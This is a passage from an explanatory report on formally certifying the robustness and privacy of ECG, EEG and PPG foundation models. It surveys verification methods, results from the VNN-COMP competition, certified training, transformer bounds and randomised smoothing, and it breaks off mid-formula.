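# Formal robustness guarantees and verifiable privacy for medical foundation models: what can currently be certified

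## What would it mean to certify a medical foundation model?

A medical foundation model is a large neural network trained once on a broad collection of patient data and then reused for many clinical tasks. Some of these models take scans or clinical notes as input. Physiological foundation models learn from signals the body produces, such as the heart's electrical activity, and are intended for tasks like detecting arrhythmias, staging sleep and spotting seizures.

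A medical foundation model's prediction may flip when the input changes slightly, and the model may reveal facts about the patients in its training data. Testing can expose either problem, while certification aims to prove mathematically that the problem stays below a stated limit. The value of such a proof depends on exactly what it states and which part of the system it covers.

### Three signals, and how a network learns from them

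An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical impulses through electrodes on the skin, and clinicians use it to detect problems with rhythm and conduction. A standard hospital ECG has twelve leads, or views of the heartbeat from different angles, while a watch usually records one. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Neurologists search it for signs of epilepsy, and sleep technicians score it in 30-second stretches, as *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) describes. Photoplethysmography (PPG) uses a light sensor on the finger or wrist to track changes in blood volume under the skin.

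Recordings with a reliable diagnosis are much scarcer than those without one, so most developers begin with a training task that needs no labels. In masked reconstruction, they hide parts of a recording and train the network to fill them in. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model*, cut ECG and PPG signals from about 1.7 million people into tenth-of-a-second pieces, hid 75% of them at random, and scored the network only on the hidden pieces.

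Contrastive learning uses pairs instead. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) treated two adjacent segments of one ECG as a matching pair and recordings from other patients as mismatches. Training makes the network's outputs more similar for the matching pair and less similar for mismatches. In *AnyPPG*, Nie, Fang and colleagues (2026) matched each stretch of PPG with the ECG from the same moment. They note that some earlier PPG models learned by telling one person's signal from another's. That is a sensible way to learn physiology, but it also rewards a network for picking up what is distinctive about each patient, which raises a privacy concern.

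After pretraining, developers keep the encoder, which turns a recording into a list of numbers called the embedding. A hospital that wants to detect atrial fibrillation (the most common sustained arrhythmia, and a cause of strokes) can freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. *FOUND-AF* (Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine public ECG encoders in this way, using the same decision-tree classifier on each and about 1.95 million ten-second windows. ECGFounder, pretrained on diagnostic labels, performed best overall.

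Alternatively, the hospital can fine-tune, training the encoder as well as the classifier on its own labelled data. This usually scores higher. Across ten EEG datasets, *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) measured an average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of at most 0.633 with frozen encoders and up to 0.707 after fine-tuning, though it attributes much of the gap to the crude averaging of embeddings before the classifier. A robustness proof applies to one particular set of weights, so a proof for the original encoder does not cover the fine-tuned one.

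### How large the models are

The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, varies several hundredfold between models. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) lists 30.67 million for ECGFounder's encoder. In *GPT-PPG*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) scaled a PPG model to a billion, and in November 2026 *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) scaled an EEG model to nearly two billion. A review, *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026), reports that ECGFounder was trained on 10.77 million ECGs, and *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) gives the training hours for REVE, an EEG model. Google's SensorFM, described in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* by Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses minute-level features from wearables rather than raw waveforms.

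| Model | Signal | Parameters | Pretraining data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, CBraMod, LaBraM | EEG | 3.19M, 4.88M, 5.82M | unlabelled EEG collections | Širca and colleagues |
| ECGFounder | ECG | 30.67M | 10.77 million ECGs from 1.82 million patients | *MS-ECG-FM*; *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* |
| HuBERT-ECG | ECG | 30M to 188M | 9.1 million ECGs | Li and colleagues; *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* |
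| REVE (base) | EEG | 69.19M | 61,415 hours | Širca and colleagues; *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* |
| SensorFM | wearable features | up to 100M | five million people | Narayanswamy and colleagues |
| GPT-PPG | PPG | 19M to 1B | over 200 million 30-second strips from intensive care | Chen and colleagues |
| Scaled LaBraM encoders | EEG | 5.8M to 1.97B | 25,067 to 79,910 hours | *LaBraM at Scale* |

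Large language models commonly have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even the small language model that *LaBraM at Scale* attached to some of its encoders has 8 billion, four times as many as the largest encoder. The gap in training data is just as wide. In *A Unified AI Approach for Continuous Monitoring of Human Health and Diseases*, Wang, Kataria and colleagues (2025) estimate that if one heartbeat counts as one token (the unit of text a language model processes), their PPG model trained on billions of tokens, while language models train on trillions.

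It isn't clear that bigger physiological models are better. In *LaBraM at Scale*, an encoder with 46 million parameters had the highest mean balanced accuracy over 23 EEG tasks, 59.05%, while the 390-million-parameter version of REVE reached 55.44%. Li and colleagues cite a 3.8-million-parameter ECG model that matches or beats pretrained models more than twenty times its size. By contrast, the largest version of SensorFM did best on 33 of 35 health tasks, but its developers had also given that version the most data. Small models that perform well would be easier to certify, because proofs get harder as networks grow.

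### One ECG and three sets of wishes

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with palpitations and a nurse records a ten-second 12-lead ECG. The machine samples each lead 500 times a second, so the recording contains 12 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 numbers. These go to the hospital's arrhythmia classifier, which runs on a vendor's server. The vendor pretrained the encoder on other hospitals' patients, and this hospital trained the small classifier on its own labelled ECGs. The system returns one answer, atrial fibrillation.

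The hospital wants to know that this answer doesn't depend on mains hum, a loose electrode or the make of the machine, and that nobody could have flipped it with a tiny, deliberately computed change to the signal (an adversarial example). It also wants to know how often the classifier errs on patients like its own.

The patient has two separate privacy interests. The ECG has just left the hospital, and the vendor may be able to read it. The hospital may also later add the ECG to its training data, and someone with the finished model might then try to infer that this person was a patient there, which is called a membership inference attack. The patient also wants a correct diagnosis, but nobody can prove correctness for a single case, because the proof would require the true diagnosis, which the classifier is there to find.

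A regulator wants claims that it can check without taking the vendor's word and that hold for the version now in use. Keeping models and training data private makes this harder. *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) lists both as private for Apple's and Google's early wearable work.

### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proved statement about a model, together with the assumptions behind the proof. For example, a certificate for a patient's ECG might state that the classifier is certain to answer "atrial fibrillation" for every recording that differs from the patient's by at most 0.01 millivolts in each of its 60,000 numbers, provided that the hospital runs exactly the weights covered by the proof. The claim is impossible to judge unless it specifies the guaranteed answer, the range of recordings, the assumptions, and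 the degree of certainty.

This certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but not that the answer is correct. A classifier that returned "atrial fibrillation" for every patient would always receive it.

In robustness certification, the set of cases covered is called the perturbation set. The main spike of a heartbeat on an ECG is often around one millivolt high, so a limit of 0.01 millivolts is roughly one per cent of it. Faint electrical noise stays within that limit, but swapping two electrodes changes the readings far more, even though the patient's condition is the same.

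The assumptions deserve the most suspicion. The hospital must be running the same weights that the proof covers, and rounding errors in its computer must not invalidate the proof. It also matters whether the 0.01 millivolt limit applies before or after preprocessing. Taleshinosrati and colleagues filtered and normalised every recording before it reached an encoder, as most such pipelines do, so a limit on the encoder's input does not by itself limit the voltages at the skin.

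The last part of a certificate is its confidence level. Some methods guarantee the result whenever their assumptions hold. Others rely on random sampling and guarantee it only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, meaning that each run has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of issuing a false certificate.

### A proof and an attack that failed

A hospital that attacks its own classifier for a week can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so finding no successful attack does not prove that none exists. If each of the 60,000 numbers in a recording may move up or down by one fixed step, there are 2^60,000 possible recordings, a figure with about 18,000 digits. A proof can cover all of them because it reasons about the whole set at once, for example by computing a range that must contain every output the set can produce.

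A successful attack proves that the model is not stable on that set, but a failed attack shows only that this method found nothing in the computing time it was given. Similarly, an attack that extracts private information shows that the model leaks at least that much, but only a proof can show that it leaks no more than some amount.

A robustness result from one test may not hold under another. Širca and colleagues added noise to EEG recordings and, separately, blanked out channels at random. Under the heaviest noise common to their tests, the BrainOmni model lost 6.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy, while the other models lost between 11.9 and 20.1. But when each channel had a one-half probability of being set to zero, BrainOmni lost the most, at 12.8 points. Removing the same channels from the input instead of zeroing them reduced that loss to 2.4 points. BrainOmni's robustness to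 noise therefore did not predict how it would handle missing channels, and its performance with missing channels depended on how the software represented them.

A paper may call a result "certified" when it has passed an empirical test but carries no formal guarantee. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that rely on traces of the recording device because certain devices go with certain diagnoses in the training data. They reverse that link on held-out records, measure how far performance falls, and remove the part of the embedding that encodes the device. They call the repair certified if it outperforms matched random removals and reduces accuracy by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The repair passed for ECGFounder, where it removed 91% of the excess vulnerability, and failed for a second model, CLEF-Small. The test is careful, and it is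 useful because a repair can fail it, but passing it doesn't support any conclusion about a device that was not in the data.

A guarantee can still be a proof when its confidence is below 100%. A statement that holds with 99.9% confidence for every recording in the set also covers recordings that nobody tried, which testing alone can't do.

### What a guarantee can be about

The robustness certificate above concerns one input. The next patient's ECG needs its own certificate, and may fail to get one.

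Other guarantees hold on average over patients. Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, can guarantee that the set contains the right diagnosis for, for example, 90% of patients, if new patients resemble those on whom the hospital calibrated it. This guarantee could hold even if the classifier missed every case of a rare arrhythmia.

Differential privacy, the main formal notion of privacy for trained models, limits how much one person's data can change what a training procedure produces. Because the guarantee applies to the procedure, nobody can confirm it from the finished weights alone.

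Finally, a guarantee can be about a computation. Cryptography or a protected part of a processor can show that the vendor's server ran the agreed model on this ECG, though not that the model performs well. Related techniques can keep the ECG hidden from the vendor during the computation.

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to a given recording within the stated limits would have altered the model's answer. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct, or that a future fault will fall within those limits.

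A privacy certificate for training guarantees that the finished model would look much the same if a patient's data had been left out, so anyone who studies the model can learn very little that depends on that patient's participation. People often assume the guarantee covers more than this. Nie and colleagues found that their PPG (pulse recording) model could identify 307 disease categories with an AUC of at least 0.70 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), including dementia at 0.81. Anyone who obtains a person's pulse recording can run such a model on it, even if that person was never in any training set, and a privacy certificate for the training does not prevent this.

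The privacy guarantee also covers only patients whose data was used in the training with differential privacy. If the hospital uses differential privacy to train its small classifier on top of ECGFounder, the certificate covers the hospital's patients but not the 1.82 million people whose ECGs were used to train the encoder.

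## How large a network can be proved stable under every small change to its input?

Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, can handle ordinary networks with tens of thousands of parameters if the changes are small enough. For larger networks, success depends less on the parameter count than on how many input numbers may change and whether the developers trained the network with verification in mind. Pretrained physiological encoders are hard to verify because they have many input numbers that may change and were not trained for verification.

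### The verification problem

An arrhythmia classifier computes a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the runner-up's. If the classifier answers "atrial fibrillation" (AF) for a recording x, and each number in x may change by up to ε, the verifier has to show that

f_AF(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every other answer j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i,

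where f_j is the score for answer j. The verifier doesn't need the smallest margin exactly. A lower bound on it is enough, as long as that bound is positive.

Proving stability would take one line of arithmetic if the network were linear. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions in real networks, most commonly the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU has two states, so a network with n of them can have up to 2^n combinations of states, each with its own linear formula.

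Nobody knows a method that always avoids this explosion. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Each problem starts from a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of c clauses over v true-or-false variables. Solving the formula means finding an assignment that makes every clause true. The designer turns the formula into a network with v inputs between 0 and 1 and a single hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs. One part of the network evaluates the formula, and the other flags any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. An unflagged input that pushes the first output to 1 exists only if the formula has a solution.

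A verifier that always settled such questions quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. This makes exact verification NP-hard, and most computer scientists think such a verifier is impossible. NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

### Bounding a margin by hand

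Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). Its margin is 1.5 − h1 − h2. Since h1 + h2 is the absolute value of x, the smallest margin is 0.5 and the answer is stable. The question is whether a verifier can prove this without trying every x.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Here h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove stability. The bound is this low because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as if they could both equal 1 at once, when h1 reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h2 only at x = −1.

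Linear relaxation, the idea behind the CROWN family of methods, avoids this mistake by writing its bounds in terms of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the upper line joins the two endpoints of the curve: ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

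The lower line can be any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU, but some slopes give much better bounds than others. Suppose the margin were 0.2 + h1 − x/2, whose true minimum is 0.2. Slopes 0 and 1 both give a bound of −0.3, while slope ½ gives exactly 0.2. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a common rule that picks slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. Either choice would fail here. The α-CROWN method instead adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps, much as in training a network, to raise the bound as far as it can.

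Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces. If x lies between 0 and 1, then h2 is zero and h1 is at most 1, so even plain intervals give a margin of at least 0.5. The other half works the same way, and the two proofs together cover every x. In larger networks, verifiers usually split on the state of a single ReLU, because a ReLU with a fixed state is linear and needs no relaxation. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies an unstable answer as stable, and complete, meaning it eventually settles every case given enough splits, though each split can double the work.

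In a deep network, each layer adds some slack to the bounds from the layer before. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods that compute bounds this way can make "stupid mistakes" when the slack is severe, but says they work well in practice. It also discusses a theoretical result that, for any function one wants to approximate, there is a network on which even plain intervals work well, though the known construction is probably exponentially large.

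### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which each tool receives a network, a set of input perturbations and a time limit, and must either prove the network stable or find a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and thirteen tools competed in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won both years. In the main track in 2026 it scored 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

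α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Branch and bound seems to account for a good part of that. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that uses optimised linear relaxation without splitting and ran without a graphics processor, managed 544 proofs.

A success rate of 94% sounds as if the field has nearly solved the problem, but almost a third of those problems concern networks with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The larger networks come with other restrictions:

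| Networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5M to 3.8M | 3,072 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000 to 68M | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138M | from a single pixel up to all 150,528 values |

Tools can now verify some properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, more than four times as many as the ECG model ECGFounder. The VGG-16 benchmark's 18 problems include changes to a single pixel, and the person who proposed the benchmark chose the pixels at random. A proof that covers changes to a few pixels does not show that the network is stable when the whole image changes. Similarly, proving that an ECG classifier tolerates any value in a handful of its 60,000 readings would not show that it tolerates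 electrical noise, which affects all of them.

The vision transformers are closer in design to many physiological encoders, but they are tiny, with two layers in one and three in the other. Even BIOT, a very small EEG foundation model, is over forty times larger. Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team deliberately made the transformers shallow and narrow and replaced their normalisation layers, because transformers are so hard to verify. The transformers correctly classify about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the permitted change is 1/255 per colour value, a single step of brightness.

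### Training a network so that proofs succeed

In certified training, developers build the verifier's bounds into the training itself. At each step they compute interval bounds for the training examples and penalise the network for a poor worst-case margin as well as for wrong answers. The network settles on weights for which even loose bounds are good enough. The competition included six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes an interval penalty with training on adversarial examples. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved stability:

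| Dataset and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
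| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so these guarantees reduce accuracy by at least ten percentage points for a change of two brightness steps and by nearly forty for eight, and few hospitals would accept either loss.

The verifier's limits may also distort the comparison between the two networks in the first rows. The wider one has a certified accuracy almost six points lower, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of its test images. If the network is stable on most of those images, it may be the more robust one. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out in 2,994 of 60,000 attempts. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the benchmark, considers verification time a bottleneck for progress, since better training is of little use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantee.

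Another approach limits how far a network can stretch distances. If a change to the input never moves the margin by more than L times the length of that change, the answer is stable under every change shorter than the margin divided by L. The smallest such L is called the margin's Lipschitz constant. Given a value for L, the certificate takes almost no computation.

The easy way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, but for ordinary networks the product is very large. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated layer constants of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 for a four-layer toy transformer. Their product is about 57,000, so a margin of 1 would guarantee stability only for changes shorter than about 0.00002. Developers of Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this problem by constraining every layer so that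 it can't stretch distances. The constraint has to be applied during training, and it restricts what the network can learn.

Long recordings are harder to certify with this method. A change of 0.01 millivolts in each of 320 readings has a length of about 0.18 millivolts (0.01 times the square root of 320). The same change in all 60,000 readings of a 12-lead ECG has a length of about 2.4 millivolts, so certifying against it requires a margin almost fourteen times larger.

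### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 produced at least one incorrect result. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

These totals count both false proofs of stability and claims of instability for which a tool failed to supply a counterexample. A hospital would lose only time over a missing counterexample, but a false proof of stability could lead it to use a bad classifier. Agate's developer traced part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

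False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers generally don't know the right answer, so they can only fault a proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks help, because the 3-SAT problems have known answers and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where standard attacks are unlikely to find them.

Rounding is a subtler problem because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while hospital computers round after every operation, and two machines may round differently. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the perturbation set, but they later realised that this could make two contradictory answers both correct. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly inside the set and checked the output with a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict still depends on the implementation for cases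 very close to the boundary.

PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For other tools, it would be sensible to accept a proof only when the bound on the margin is much larger than the rounding errors. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A regulator could then rely on a small checker instead of a vendor's entire verifier.

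### Verified seizure and arrhythmia networks

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) applied these methods to EEG and ECG in *VNN*. They trained a separate small network for each of 23 people with epilepsy and each of 14 people with more than one type of heartbeat in their recordings. The seizure networks take 2,048 numbers from two pairs of scalp electrodes, about four seconds of signal at 256 samples a second, and have three hidden layers. The arrhythmia networks take 320 numbers, just under a second of ECG, and have two hidden layers. Judging by the layer sizes, an arrhythmia network has at most about 40,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as ECGFounder.

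Baninajjar and colleagues set many of the weights in existing networks to zero to make the networks easier to verify, since fewer connections let less slack build up. Their method takes one layer at a time and solves a linear program that minimizes the sum of the layer's absolute weights while keeping the predicted class of every validation recording unchanged. They then ran two incomplete verifiers, ERAN and SafeDeep, on the original and sparse networks.

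| | Seizure networks (EEG) | Arrhythmia networks (ECG) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, one per patient | 23 | 14 |
| Largest change tested, per input number | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy before | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy after | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Largest gain in verified samples, ERAN | 9 times | 34 times |
| Largest gain in verified samples, SafeDeep | 24 times | 30 times |

The multiples are less impressive because they start from low percentages. No network can have more than 100% of its samples verified, so a 34-fold gain means the verifier had proved at most 3% of samples stable for the original networks at that size of change. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the largest gain, 76-fold, was a rise from 0.5% to 38%. The test sets were also small. Patients in the seizure dataset contributed 252 samples on average, a fifth of which were used for testing, and one patient contributed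 only 44 in total.

Still, part of the improvement comes from the sparse networks being more stable, not just easier to analyse. Baninajjar and colleagues checked this with Marabou, a complete verifier, on their smallest digit network, which has two layers of 50 units. They posed 1,800 questions such as "can any permitted change make the network classify this image as that digit?" In 269 cases the original network was unstable and the sparse one was provably stable, and in none was the reverse true. For the larger digit networks, Marabou exceeded its ten-minute limit on more than three-quarters of the questions.

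So ECG and EEG classifiers can be certified, at least for networks of this size. But they are very different from foundation models, because each one serves a single patient and needs labelled recordings from that patient before it can work.

### Why transformers loosen the bounds

Many physiological encoders, including LaBraM and HuBERT-ECG, are transformers. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors called tokens, one for each short stretch of signal, and combines information across tokens through attention. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key to get a list of scores. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output for that token is the weighted average of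 all the tokens' values.

To bound an attention score, a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain quantities. If a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k, but a linear relaxation uses only one linear upper bound. If it uses q, the bound allows a product of 1 at q = 1 and k = 0, where the true product is 0. Liu and colleagues found that choosing between the two bounds is the same problem as choosing the slope of a ReLU's lower bound, and they used an optimiser to find the best blend of the two for every product in the network.

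Softmax also loosens the bounds when each attention weight is bounded separately, because this ignores the fact that the weights must add up to one. Zhang and colleagues give a small example with three weights that lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5. But the lower ends already add up to one, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

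*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact worst case when each score has a separate range, so no tighter bound is possible at this step from those ranges alone. The paper proves that the worst case always puts every score at the top or bottom of its range. It also proves that, once the tokens are sorted by their effect on the margin, a verifier with K tokens needs to check only K + 1 combinations instead of 2^K. On a one-layer attention model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 tokens, this raised the share of correctly classified images that could be proved stable from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a smaller permitted change, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

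Even this exact method certifies fewer cases as inputs get longer. In a test on synthetic data, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none of 600 with 32 or more. Their figures suggest that the decline came from the cases becoming less stable as well as from slack in the bound. Between 4 and 32 tokens, the average gap between the proved bound and the best attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.53, while the margin that remained after the best attack shrank from about 0.25 to 0.07. Even at 4 tokens, the average gap was larger than the remaining margin. Pretrained models may have larger margins, but their inputs also have more tokens. If a model uses tenth-of-a-second pieces, as Gu and colleagues did for ECG and PPG, a ten-second recording produces 100 tokens per lead.

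Layer normalisation also makes verification harder, because it divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which varies with the input. If the verifier can only bound the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the result of the division is uncertain by a factor of ten. Researchers often avoid this problem by changing the model. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation, which divides by a fixed number once training is over, and Liu and colleagues left the division out of their standard models. A hospital that downloads a pretrained encoder can't make these changes without retraining it.

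Of the sound methods, Liu and colleagues' may come closest to handling a network the size of a physiological encoder. They tested it on transformers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact language model whose four layers hold about 4.5 million weights, close to the size of the EEG model CBraMod. On six-layer models, it proved stability for changes up to 3.6 times larger than the previous method could handle. But every test allowed only one word per sentence to change. The EEG equivalent would be noise confined to one short stretch of the recording.

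### Has anyone certified GPT-2?

Zhang and colleagues report robustness proofs for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, in the same range as the larger ECG encoders, so similar proofs may be feasible for those encoders. For 50 text inputs, the researchers tested whether the model's most likely next word stays the same when every number in the vectors representing the input words can change slightly. They certified 98% of the inputs for changes of up to 0.0005, 92% for 0.001 and 40% for 0.002, taking about 22 seconds each.

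The method replaces the whole network with a linear approximation around the original input. A proof requires an upper limit on the approximation's error over the entire perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for that limit but cannot evaluate it for a transformer, so they estimate it by sampling 30 points from the set and inflating the largest value they find. They handle the thousands of less likely next words similarly, sampling 20 changes and multiplying the largest effect by a safety factor.

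That factor was originally 1.5, but an attack then changed the predictions for two inputs that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.0, which reduced the certified share at the largest change from 54% to 40%. No attack has contradicted a certificate since. They checked 450 combinations of input and change size, 150 for GPT-2 and 300 for BERT-tiny, a much smaller model.

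This is careful testing, but the results are not proofs. The paper argues that they are sound because a strict formula for the upper limit on the error always gives a larger number than the sampled estimate, but the true error could lie between the two. Using the strict formula instead would give a proof, but it is far too loose. In one case on the toy transformer it gives 249, where the sampled estimate is 0.22, and a bound that wide would almost certainly certify nothing.

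In the first layer of GPT-2, where no sampling is necessary, Zhang and colleagues proved for 70.2% of the cases they tested that the token with the largest attention weight stays the same under changes of 0.001. This result is useful for people who study how the model works, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the output.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter standard of proof. It verifies a simplified circuit at the scale of GPT-2 in exact fractions, so rounding cannot invalidate the result. But its claim is much narrower, because the proof covers only a finite list of prompts, one at a time. It also allows changes only to the last internal vector, just before the model computes its scores and after all the steps that make transformers hard to verify.

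### Which physiological models are within reach

Small networks trained for one task can now be proved stable. The arrhythmia networks of Baninajjar and colleagues date from 2024, and tools have improved since. A developer who used certified training and kept the input short, for example one lead at a low sampling rate, could probably verify a considerably larger network than theirs. The image results suggest that this network would be less accurate, though the loss on ECGs may differ from the loss on photographs. A proof of stability would not show whether changes this small are the ones that matter in a clinic.

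A classifier head on a frozen encoder is even easier to certify. If the head is linear, the certified radius is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' weights. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses the same formula for its final vector. Say an embedding has three numbers, the weights for "atrial fibrillation" and "normal rhythm" differ by 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and the margin is 0.4. The absolute differences add up to 1, so the answer holds as long as no number in the embedding moves by 0.4 or more. Current tools can certify a head with one hidden layer almost as easily.

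But this guarantee only covers changes to the embedding. A loose electrode or a deliberate attack changes the voltages, which the encoder then turns into a new embedding, and the head's certificate does not limit how far that embedding moves. Bounding that movement would require bounding the encoder, which is the hard problem that freezing it seemed to avoid. Given a Lipschitz constant for the encoder, one could divide the certified radius in the embedding by that constant to get a certified radius for the signal. If the constant were anything like the toy transformer's 57,000, the radius for the signal would be tiny.

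One of the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP is a small network that runs on top of a frozen language model and screens medical queries. Its designers reworded each sentence in many ways, computed the embeddings, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verification tools then tried to prove that the network gives the same answer at every point in the box. A hospital could do this with noisy copies of an ECG, which would be a better test than checking the copies alone. However, another noisy copy might land outside the box, so the proof would not cover every small change to the signal.

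Current methods cannot yet verify whole encoders, as developers now train them, for useful perturbation sets. The smallest EEG models are about as large as the largest transformer that Liu and colleagues verified, but noise in an EEG affects every token, not just one. ECGFounder and the larger models are even harder to verify. Developers could pretrain an encoder with Lipschitz constraints or certified training, though they would have to maintain those constraints through every round of fine-tuning. A less demanding option might be to train a small network to imitate the large one on a single task, then verify and deploy only the small one. Developers who want to keep the large encoder can use randomised smoothing, which can produce a certificate without bounding the network's internals, but the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

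## Can random noise certify a model too large to verify?

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The proof depends only on how many copies get each answer, so the procedure is the same for a network with four thousand parameters or two billion. But the classifier has to run a thousand times or more for each certificate and give consistent answers on noisy input. For an ECG with 60,000 readings, the certificate also covers only very small changes.

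### From votes to a radius

Let f be the hospital's arrhythmia classifier and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each reading. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f gives most often:

g(x) = the answer c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so a program estimates them by sampling. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* is one of many papers that use the same procedure, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) introduced in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. As *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets it out, the program first runs f on a small batch of noisy copies to pick a candidate answer. It then draws a fresh, larger batch, counts the votes for that candidate, and calculates a lower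 confidence bound p on the candidate's true share. The second batch has to be fresh because an answer picked for winning one batch will tend to look stronger in that batch than it really is. If p is no more than one half, the program abstains. Otherwise it certifies the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

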